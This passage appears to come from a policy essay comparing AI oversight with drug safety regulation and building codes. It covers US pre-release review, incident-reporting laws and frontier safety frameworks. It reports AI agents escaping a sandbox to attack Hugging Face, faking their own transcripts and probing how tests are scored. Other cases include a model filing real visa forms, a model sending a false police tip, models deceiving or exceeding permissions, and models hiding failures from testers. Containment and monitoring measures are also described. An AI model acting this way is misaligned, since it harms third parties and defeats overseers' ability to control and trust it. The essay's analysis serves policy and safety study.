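The 30 days run before the model reaches trusted partners, so the arrangement resembles an earlier stage of drug regulation. A company that wants to begin human trials sends the FDA its plans and waits 30 days, and the agency can put the trial on hold during that time. Trump's order gives the government a similar period to look at a model, but no power to stop the developer. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that developers could decline to take part and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Industry representatives had argued that a longer period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President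 Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

In August the White House said it would not publish the framework, whereas the FDA publishes its trial requirements and its reviews of the new drugs it approves. Semafor acknowledged that nobody approves medicines by secret methods, but argued that the government had little to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. The government might also want to keep what it learns about new cyberweapons private. De Mooy answers that officials can keep test methods secret while publishing the rules. American export controls long did this for encryption, by publishing the key length above which a product needed a licence.

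### Nineteen days without Claude

Soon after Trump signed the order, Anthropic decided to give more people access to its Fable and Mythos models. The White House then used its export-control powers, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods abroad, to bar foreign nationals from using the models, even those living in the United States. Anthropic said it could not enforce such a rule and had to shut them down. They were unavailable for 19 days, according to De Mooy.

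Cato says the public learned little about the episode. People heard only through the press that another private company had claimed users could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said officials had tested the model and assured the company it was safe. The government gave its reasons verbally, without a report from expert evaluators, and lifted the controls after private talks. Fable came back with tighter safeguards that pass requests to a weaker model more often. Cato concludes that developers who refuse the voluntary tests can expect retaliation. But Anthropic said it had cooperated, so the episode is better evidence that cooperation did not protect the company.

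In American drug law, an emergency suspension is a closer equivalent to this than an approval decision. If a drug on sale poses an imminent hazard to public health, the health secretary can suspend its approval at once, but must promptly notify the company and offer it a hearing. The government used that power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. Officials had identified a specific harm, and the law set a standard for acting on it and a procedure for disputing the decision. Like phenformin's patients, Anthropic's customers had to find a substitute quickly, but nobody had told them under what conditions the models would return.

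OpenAI's GPT-5.6 faced a milder intervention. The company reportedly delayed the full release at the White House's request, and for two weeks only selected users had access. De Mooy says the episode left basic questions open, including when the 30 days start, when officials can extend them and what happens when they run out. About 100 organisations had early access in August, and the government had not published how it chose them. By contrast, when the FDA delays a drug, it sends the company a letter listing what is wrong with the application.

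### Trial phases without a regulator

Developers also stage their releases voluntarily. In September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations before offering it to paying ChatGPT users, and said that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities. Drug companies similarly move from a few dozen volunteers to thousands of patients, and in both cases a failure among the first users affects fewer people.

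However, the first users of a model usually don't represent the public well. A developer picks organisations it trusts, which are the least likely to misuse the model, so a quiet first month is weak evidence of what criminals will do with it and only slightly better evidence about accidents. If none of 100 organisations had a serious problem, then by the rule of three, up to about 3% of similar organisations could still have one. Drug researchers also name a primary endpoint in advance, use a control group and often report to an independent safety board. Developers can monitor their early users closely, but nothing obliges them to do any of this.

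At the end of September OpenAI put off releasing another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Entrepreneur reports that in tests the model had been deceptive and had gone beyond what users authorised. Earlier that month OpenAI had reported that an unreleased model misrepresented its actions more often than previous products, and sometimes acted without asking permission. *“AI 教父”辛顿提议 AI 行业建立 FDA 式审批机制* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model had improved at long, difficult tasks but still fell short in respecting permissions and reporting what it had done.

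Drug companies routinely make decisions like this. Most drugs that enter trials never reach the market, and often the company drops the drug before FDA has to refuse it. The companies know that FDA will eventually see the data, so they have little to gain from pressing on with a bad drug. OpenAI had no such regulator, so it could change its mind about GPT-6.1 Astra without asking anyone, and a competitor could release a similar model.

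### Who would hold the veto

In the United States, therefore, only the developer can veto its own models, unless the White House finds a power it can use, as it did with Anthropic. In September, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord that relies mainly on voluntary measures such as safety audits, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

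Some members of Congress want to go further. A draft Senate bill would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In the House, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* (2026) explains that developers would have to give NSA access to powerful models before release, and again after substantial modification. The agency would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release.

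This comes close to approval regulation, except that a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Under the American drug act of 1938, an application similarly took effect automatically after 60 days unless FDA objected. Kelsey held back thalidomide by repeatedly telling the manufacturer that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Congress abolished automatic approval in 1962. De Mooy still favours release by default for AI, because it would force officials to state a legal reason for any longer delay. That protects developers from an idle or hostile government, but an agency with too few experts would approve models it had not examined.

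Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Some Republicans also support rules for the most powerful models, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each house, which means about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate even if every Democrat agreed.

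## Would adverse-event reporting work for general-purpose AI?

A regulator that can't block an AI model's release could still learn from what goes wrong once people use it, as American health officials learned from RotaShield. Several governments now require AI developers to report certain incidents. Before these requirements, doctors had begun to copy drug-reporting practices for the AI tools in their hospitals.

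### Algorithmovigilance

Peter Embí, a doctor who studies medical computing, coined the word "algorithmovigilance" by analogy with pharmacovigilance. He proposed the idea in a 2021 commentary, according to the Regenstrief Institute, the American research centre he then led. Embí (2024) defined it for a federal advisory committee as evaluating, monitoring, understanding and preventing the harmful effects of algorithms in health care.

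*Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) lists five practices that hospitals could adopt from drug safety to monitor algorithms. A program that reads chest X-rays might miss a collapsed lung, for example.

1. Hospitals keep testing the program after approval, on patients from later years and other places, and watch how staff use it.
2. Anyone who comes into contact with the program can report the miss. The report names the program's version, the scanner, the software that prepared the image and the events that led up to the mistake.
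3. Every hospital describes its data and its programs in the same terms, so that analysts can combine reports.
4. Investigators work out the cause. They run the same image again, then change one component at a time to see whether the fault lies in the program, the scanner or something else.
5. Doctors receive a document listing the program's known failures by seriousness and frequency, and patients receive a simpler one.

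The fourth practice, repeating an exposure to see whether the harm returns, is easier for software than for drugs. A doctor who suspects a drug can stop it and later give it again, but this may injure the patient, whereas running a program again on the same X-ray does not.

Hospitals have begun to monitor the AI tools they use. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in use at Stanford Health Care, where staff check that each tool runs properly, performs well and has a useful effect, and have a mandate to act when it fails. Most proposals were still conceptual, however, according to a January 2026 column in Clinical Leader.

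Embí's team at Vanderbilt University built a dashboard called VAMOS, which displays each program's accuracy, its fairness to different groups of patients and how staff respond to its alerts. The team can correct a program or pause it. *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (Salwei, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes nine design sessions with clinicians, managers and engineers, held because few such tools existed. Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative* reports that other American health systems are now joining the collaborative, although Embí calls the current dashboard version 1.0. In Britain, *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tested a similar platform for radiology programs at two NHS sites, but only in simulation. Like the FDA's Sentinel System, the platform leaves patient records at the sites that hold them.

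Survey figures look better than this. According to ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, a US government analysis, 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 79% did some monitoring or evaluation after installing it, and 58% did so for all or most of their programs. But the hospitals were reporting on themselves, only about half of those invited replied, and a hospital could answer yes without being as thorough as Stanford.

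Hospitals can also check whether an AI program was right more easily than a chatbot's developer can. One program Vanderbilt monitors predicts which patients will soon be readmitted, and staff know within weeks whether it was right. Nobody routinely finds out whether a chatbot's advice on a lease or a rash was right. Embí himself says that parts of the comparison with drugs hold up and others don't.

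### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious test so far of how people learn about failures of general-purpose AI came in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. Its researchers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and confined the agents, which are models that work through a task on their own, to an isolated environment without internet access. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how the agents, without any human telling them to, exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face.

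Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had carried it out from beginning to end. Meanwhile, OpenAI had been investigating odd behaviour by its agents. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and heard that it already had. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

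The first accounts were incomplete. In July, people thought that one or two agents were involved and wanted the answers to the test. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, to examine what the agents had done. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. In its technical report, OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to a research model that it used only internally, and identified other organisations whose exposed credentials the agents had used.

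There had been warnings before the attack. The behaviour behind it first appeared in OpenAI's research environment in May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. That month OpenAI's agents also flooded RubyGems, a public library of software components, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. In June, an Australian government health portal was breached. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

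### Forms filed on a real government website

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a less harmful case, which Anthropic disclosed in October. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American visa application. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

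Anthropic also disclosed that in July a model had sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic did not notice until late September, and told the police in early October. The police complained about the delay. A legal reporting deadline would have done little to shorten it, because such deadlines usually start when a company learns of an incident, and most of the delay came before that.

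### What developers have to report

No one law covered all these events. The main American and European rules stand as follows.

| | In force | What developers report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Since August 2025 | "Serious incidents" involving the most capable models | Two days for damage to critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death |
| California | Since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents", most of which require physical injury | 15 days |
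| New York | From January 2027 | The same as California | 72 hours |
| US federal government | Voluntary guidance since October 2026 | Incidents and near misses in which an agent escapes control | Officials are still designing the process |

*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, gives the EU deadlines. In New York, the 72 hours start when a company decides an incident has happened or has good reason to believe one has. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company must alert the police or another authority within 24 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the news site Infobae. Illinois will start enforcing a similar law at the same time.

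The behavioural scientist Tsipursky wants Australia to set up a national register of near misses, and thinks it could begin one sooner than it could pass a law. He would start with government agencies and high-impact systems and widen the register as regulators learn.

### Why the break-in fell below California's threshold

California officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the governor's emergency office, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the attack "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53, the state's law on advanced AI.

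Three of SB 53's four categories of incident depend on the harm caused. A developer must report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if someone is killed or injured. It must report a catastrophe if more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured, or if the damage exceeds $1 billion. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it would not meet the injury requirement for theft or loss of control.

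The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, and Arnold and Llerena check the incident against each of its conditions. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may just have used every available means to solve the task. The attack happened during an evaluation, but that would exclude it only if OpenAI had designed the evaluation to provoke such deception, which it had not. The incident must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". This condition is the hardest to meet, because the break-in caused limited financial harm, far short of 50 deaths.

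According to an official analysis for the California Assembly, changes to the state's bill narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* noted that New York's bill, by contrast, covered incidents with only the potential for serious harm. But the law New York finally passed uses California's definition, as does Illinois's law.

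American doctors can report a drug reaction on suspicion alone. If they'd had to wait for 50 deaths, the vaccine RotaShield might have stayed on sale for years. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often cannot know whether an incident shows a catastrophic risk until someone has investigated it, and that a report is supposed to start the investigation. They add that a government would probably learn about an event that killed dozens of people without a report.

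LawAI, which covered the European rules in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026), has also proposed changes to SB 53. The changes would replace the hard judgements with observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack by itself, and require a report whether or not anyone was hurt. California's governor has ordered officials to recommend a definition that would cover cases like Hugging Face.

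### Why OpenAI told the EU

OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, which oversees the most capable models, but it is unclear whether the law required this. Lawmakers wrote the EU's definition of a serious incident for AI systems with a particular purpose, such as a program that screens job applicants, and added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. The definition covers deaths and serious injuries, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property could plausibly describe the Hugging Face attack, and LawAI notes that "property" here seems to mean physical objects.

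The European Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice that OpenAI signed does the same, but neither document binds a court.

The law also applies mainly to models on the EU market, and the research model behind most of the attack was never meant for release. The case for applying the law was stronger because OpenAI's agents also used GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on public sale on 9 July, during the incident. The Act might not cover an attack by unreleased models alone, because it exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. According to MLex (2026), lawmakers and legal experts are debating how the exemption applies when a model gets out of a supposedly closed test.

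OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident to the AI Office, according to LawAI, and has not said whether it reported the Australian one. Companies that fail to make a required report can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*). But the fine is a weak deterrent when a company can reasonably argue that it had no duty to report.

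The American federal definition, which Hoefer describes, is the closest fit. Three agencies issued voluntary guidance in October that counts it as an incident when an agent takes significant actions nobody instructed and these compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. Both the visa forms and the Hugging Face attack seem to qualify. The definition excludes cases where an agent misbehaves because an attacker fed it malicious instructions, since a person caused the failure. The White House's new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and has put a defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process.

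### Reports without investigations

Under SB 53, a developer that must report an incident need only give the date, the reason it qualifies, whether the model was in internal use, and a short description. The law gives state officials no power to demand a follow-up or a technical investigation. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a brief from GovAI, a British-founded research centre, notes that the EU does not require an outside investigation either.

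Outsiders investigated the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI invited them, and OpenAI set the limits. It asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That excluded warning signs that began in May. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI had acted properly on what it knew. The investigators of the Champlain Towers South collapse, by contrast, could go back as far as the original design.

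GovAI proposes requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and requiring developers to keep the relevant data. LawAI wants California to be able to demand records and testimony, and to confidentially warn other developers exposed to the same weakness.

Stricter rules may also make companies less forthcoming. A frank report explains what engineers knew and when, which a plaintiff or prosecutor could use against the company. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, think New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. GovAI and LawAI both suggest protecting those who report early. American aviation has done this since the 1970s. A pilot who makes an unintentional mistake and promptly reports it to a programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The protection does not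 cover accidents or crimes. A similar scheme for AI would also need limits, or companies could escape penalties for recklessness just by reporting it.

### What drug reports have that AI reports lack

Even a perfectly honest AI report would be harder to use than a report about a drug, for four reasons.

The first is vocabulary. FDA staff code each event from a standard dictionary, but as of July 2025 there was no agreed definition even of an AI "incident", according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). One analyst might file the Hugging Face attack under cybercrime, another under loss of control and a third under cheating on tests, so their counts for those categories would differ.

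Drug reports also name the product, often down to the batch number. A chatbot's user may not know which model produced an answer, because many companies build products on other companies' models and sell them under their own names. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had attacked it, but OpenAI did not publicly admit its role until five days later. GovAI therefore wants more reliable ways of tracing an agent to whoever runs it. Matias and Zhang would require reports from every company between the developer and the user, because developers cannot observe what happens when other people run models with published weights on their own computers.

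Doctors make good reporters because they see many patients, know roughly what is normal and usually have no stake in the drug. General-purpose AI has few such reporters. A survey by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found only two organisations actively collecting AI incidents from the public. New York will let anyone report a suspected incident, but people can do this only if they know an AI was involved. The Philadelphia police could not have reported the false tip they received as an AI incident without knowing that a model had sent it.

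Without such reporters, the less obvious harms are likely to go unnoticed, as Vioxx's did. If a chatbot gives slightly bad financial advice to a million people, most will lose a little money and blame the market.

The fourth thing missing is a count of the people exposed. For drugs, regulators can get this from insurance records. Anthropic knows how many tests it ran, but an official who learned only about the 20 visa forms could not judge how common the behaviour was. The rate would be one in 100 if there were 2,000 tests, and one in 100,000 if there were 2 million. For the same reason, the count of 10,196 AI incidents and hazards since 2014 that Balendran and colleagues cite is weak evidence about whether AI has become more dangerous, since far more people now use it.

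### What AI developers can do that drug companies cannot

In other ways AI is easier to monitor than any drug. Developers can log every message an agent sends and every command it runs, while nobody records what a tablet does inside a patient. Developers can therefore look back for incidents that nobody reported, which a drug company can't do with heart attacks. Matias and Zhang report that after the Hugging Face attack, developers looked for similar incidents and found some that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

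Searching logs is still laborious when incidents are rare. Suppose a developer has records of 10 million agent runs, and 100 of them contain an unnoticed incident. An automated check that catches 90% of the incidents and wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000 would flag 90 real incidents and about 10,000 harmless runs, so staff would have to read about 112 flagged runs for each real incident. Balendran and colleagues also warn that logs often leave out the circumstances in which an error occurred. According to LawAI, some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack faked their own transcripts, so investigators can't always trust the records.

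Developers can also recreate an incident by giving a model the same instructions thousands of times in a sealed environment and seeing how often it repeats the behaviour. This works less well if the model recognises that it is in a test.

The biggest advantage over drugs is that faults can be fixed quickly. When Merck withdrew Vioxx, patients still had tablets at home. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can correct it for everyone at once, or switch it off. But a correction can introduce new faults, which also reach everyone at once. Balendran and colleagues advise testing an updated model on the old cases before releasing it.

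None of this helps once a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Matias and Zhang note that in June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on ordinary local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. Even if a regulator received a good report about such a worm, no one could correct all the copies of the model already in use.

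### When the first event is a catastrophe

Adverse-event reporting protects later users only after earlier ones have been harmed. If regulators act after three reports and people report 6% of cases, about 50 cases will occur before they act. That is acceptable for a useful drug if each case is a treatable rash. If one case could kill millions of people, even a system that acted on the first report would be too late.

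Reporting near misses could help, because it lets regulators learn from events that did no harm. Suppose a failure causes 100 near misses for every catastrophe, in random order. If people report every near miss and developers fix the problem after the first report, the chance that a catastrophe happens before the fix is one in 101, or about 1%. If people report only 6% of near misses, leaving six reports for every catastrophe, the chance rises to one in seven, or about 14%.

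| | Developers act after one report | Developers act after three reports |
|---|---|---|
| People report every near miss | 1% | 3% |
| People report 6% of near misses | 14% | 37% |
| People report no near misses | 100% | 100% |

The bottom row is roughly what happens under a law that applies only after someone has been hurt. In 2026, the RubyGems incident and OpenAI's other warning signs were near misses of this kind, and they led to no outside investigation before the agents attacked Hugging Face.

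Nobody knows the ratio of near misses to catastrophes for AI, and for some failures it may be zero. The heart drugs in CAST, for example, caused no milder events for doctors to report. Matias and Zhang warn that developers train some models in ways that reward the models for misleading testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to prevent this. If a model had learned to conceal its failures, there would be few near misses to report.

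## Could general-purpose AI have a building code?

Incident reports make later products safer only if somebody turns them into design rules, as American engineers did after boiler explosions. AI developers have much less to work with than the committees that wrote the boiler and concrete codes. Those committees knew the main ways boilers and concrete structures failed, and had tested many of their rules against those failures. They could state a safety margin in pounds, and inspectors could check the work. They used past failures and the buildings that had stood to help decide how large the margin should be.

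### What AI developers have so far

The first thing missing is a list of specific failure modes. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to the legal duties of companies with the most capable models, every developer must assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. These are kinds of harm, whereas an engineer's failure mode is more specific, such as a diagonal crack opening near a beam's support, and usually suggests a remedy.

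Developers do know some failure modes in this narrower sense, including cheating on tests, hiding actions from the user and going beyond what the user authorised. But the list keeps growing. OpenAI did not discover calculator hacking until GPT-5.1, and nobody can predict what its next model will add.

Developers also have few rules with a known effect. A designer who adds stirrups to a beam can calculate how much more shear it will carry. An AI developer can remove dangerous material from the training data or train a model to refuse certain requests, but has to test the finished model to see how much this helped. The refusals then become less effective as users find ways around them. The EU Code's safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, calls for safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" but gives no figure for how robust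 they must be.

General-purpose AI also lacks a common unit, although OpenAI suggested one at the start of December 2026. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Before a model crossed each limit, its developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. To judge when a model is about to cross a limit, Altman and Brockman favour perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure about the next piece of text as if it had eight equally likely options.

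Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. One reason is that models divide text into pieces differently. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of one in 64. If one treats the word as a single piece, its perplexity on that word is 64. If the other splits it into two, its perplexity is √64, or 8, although it predicted the word no better. Researchers can correct for this, but Pachocki adds that perplexity also misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from internal code, so nobody outside can check them. A regulator could not determine how much harm a model could do even from a perfect measure of prediction.

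Finding enough inspectors may be easier than people expect. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, and supported a proposal to give the European Commission's AI safety unit 100 staff, or roughly 7 to 20 per company. But while a building inspector can check the steel on site against a drawing and the drawing against a code, these officials have no equally definite standard for checking a model.

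The record of AI failures is short and goes out of date quickly. Bruce Ellingwood's group could calibrate its safety targets against existing buildings because a beam built today behaves like one built fifty years ago. A clean record for last year's AI model is much weaker evidence about a model with new abilities. The drafters wanted officials to review the safety chapter about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. At the rate OpenAI released successors to GPT-5, it would release about ten models between reviews.

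### Why a capability threshold is not a safety margin

Developers have meanwhile written rules for themselves. METR proposed the frontier safety policy in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve of them. Most rely on what Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) calls if-then commitments, which require a developer to have safeguards Y in place if a model can do X, and to delay the model if they are not ready. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development.

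A cautious developer sets its threshold for new safeguards below the level of ability it thinks is dangerous. For example, it might require them at 50% on a test of laboratory skills if it believes a model becomes dangerous at about 70%. A beam's safety margin is the gap between its load and its strength, both in pounds. The 50% and 70% scores both measure the model's ability, which corresponds to the load, so the 20-point buffer between them doesn't measure the strength of the safeguards.

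The buffer gives the developer time to prepare. If scores rise by 5 points a month, the developer has four months before the model reaches 70%. If a new training method adds 25 points in one release, the developer has no time. Like a mark on a riverbank that shows when a town should start evacuating, the buffer is a useful warning but adds no protection. Unlike a beam's safety margin, which remains while people use the building, the buffer shrinks as the developer's models improve.

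Nobody can calculate a probability of failure from the buffer, either. Engineers can calculate a reliability index because they have broken thousands of beams and know how far the results differ from the formula's predictions. AI developers have no comparable data on how far a model's real ability differs from its score. If a test understates ability by 25 points, a model that scores 50% has already passed the dangerous level.

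*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) looks mainly at the first version of Anthropic's framework. Kasirzadeh argued that developers set quantitative thresholds without rigorous justification. She also found weak accountability for the worst kind of mistake, in which a company rates a dangerous model as safe.

A company can also rewrite its own framework whenever it likes, whereas an engineer who dislikes the concrete code has to persuade a committee to change it. A company may have good reasons for rewriting its framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes one such revision. OpenAI also has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with Californian and European law in mind.

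### How the EU's Code of Practice differs from a standard

The European Commission published the Code of Practice in July 2025. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) names Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald as the chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter. CSET describes that chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may influence expectations outside Europe.

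The Code has less legal force than a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once a reference to the standard appears in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following it meets the legal duties it covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. Companies can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces the Code's warning that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may choose other ways to comply, and that the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Meta refused to sign the Code, but signing has a practical benefit, because the Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account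 when it sets a fine.

Under the AI Act, companies may rely on the Code until a harmonised standard appears. Since 2023, the standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have been working on the Commission's first request, which covers high-risk systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, rather than general-purpose models. They missed their 2025 deadline, and that November the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, largely because the standards were not ready.

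### A clause of the Code beside a rule for beams

The Code's fourth commitment is its closest equivalent to a structural rule in a building code. It requires developers to decide whether each risk from a model is acceptable, and to include a safety margin in that decision. The table compares the commitment's main clauses, in Measures 4.1 and 4.2, with the American rule for shear in a concrete beam.

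| | Shear in a concrete beam | The Code's fourth commitment |
|---|---|---|
| What might go wrong | One member breaks along a diagonal crack | Any "systemic risk" that the developer has identified |
| Unit | Pounds of force | Tiers of capability, which must be measurable but which the developer defines |
| Allowance for the load | 1.2 × dead load + 1.6 × live load | Changes in the source of risk, such as a model that improves after the assessment |
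| Allowance for errors in the method | Part of the 0.75 factor | Weak assessments, such as tests that do not bring out a model's full abilities |
| Allowance for low strength | Part of the 0.75 factor | Safeguards that people get around or switch off |
| Size of the margin | The committee's factors | "Appropriate for the systemic risk" |
| If the design fails the check | Add concrete or stirrups | Hold the model back or withdraw it, add safeguards and assess it again |

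The drafters allowed for the same sources of uncertainty as the engineers but left out the numbers. Any engineer who checked the 12-inch-wide beam from the earlier example would ask for stirrups. By contrast, two developers with identical models could define different tiers and reach opposite decisions, and both might comply.

Developers may also estimate a risk in words, such as "moderate", and nobody can calculate a reliability index from a word. METR (2025), a template for a framework based on the Code, similarly calls for "appropriate safety margins" without giving a figure.

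The boiler committee had no theory behind its safety factor of five either, but it could calculate a boiler's bursting pressure and divide it by five. The drafters of the Code couldn't set a number that way, because there is no comparable figure to divide for a model's risk of helping someone build a weapon. A made-up figure would also look more scientific than it was.

The Code may still produce evidence for better rules. Before putting a model on the market, a developer must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the release and describes its safety margins. Officials can therefore compare the margins that different companies consider appropriate, and later compare them with what went wrong.

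### Rules for what surrounds a model

Rules for the computers on which developers train and test a model look much more like a building code. On 16 October 2026 the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten voluntary practices. (The Trump administration calls advanced AI "super intelligence".) Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the practices the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the isolated environments used in AI tests.

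The agencies advise developers to give an agent access only to the tools and data its task requires, and to let it contact only addresses on an approved list, through a gateway that staff monitor. They also advise using computing infrastructure once and then discarding it, and blocking routes by which an agent could copy a model's weights. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises the later practices, which include planting "canaries" that reveal when an agent has reached somewhere it shouldn't. The agencies also advise developers to have rules for shutting agents down when monitoring fails or someone tampers with it, and to check that every layer of containment works before restarting.

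An inspector could check most of this, including whether a machine has a route to the internet, who can copy the weights, and whether agents can alter their own logs. But she could not tell from a model's weights whether it will deceive its users. This suggests that, for now, people can write codes only for a model's surroundings.

However, an agent's surroundings are less like a building than this suggests, because an agent, unlike the loads on a building, can search for weak points. OpenAI tightened its controls after the Hugging Face break-in, but in September another agent found a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The three agencies tell developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

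Developers try to compensate with several layers of protection, but one clever agent may defeat them all. Suppose an agent escapes its isolated environment in one run out of 100, and the monitoring software misses one escape in ten. If the two failures are independent, one run in 1,000 ends in an unnoticed escape. If an agent able to escape can also fool the monitor half the time, one run in 200 does. Nobody has enough data to say which figure is closer to the truth.

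The agencies' guidance is also unfinished, and they leave a common scale for incident severity to future work. NIST plans to revise its main incident-response guide for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. At a workshop on the subject with more than 400 people, participants warned that an agent might do damage faster than staff could respond.

### Can anyone write rules for the model itself?

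Developers can write rules for training a model, and some are as easy to check as the spacing of steel bars. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026, described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, include several. Under these guidelines, the automated graders that reward or penalise a model should not see its step-by-step reasoning, because a model penalised for what it writes there might learn to hide its intentions. Developers should clean the training tasks so that they do not reward cheating, track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set limits beyond which they will not proceed.

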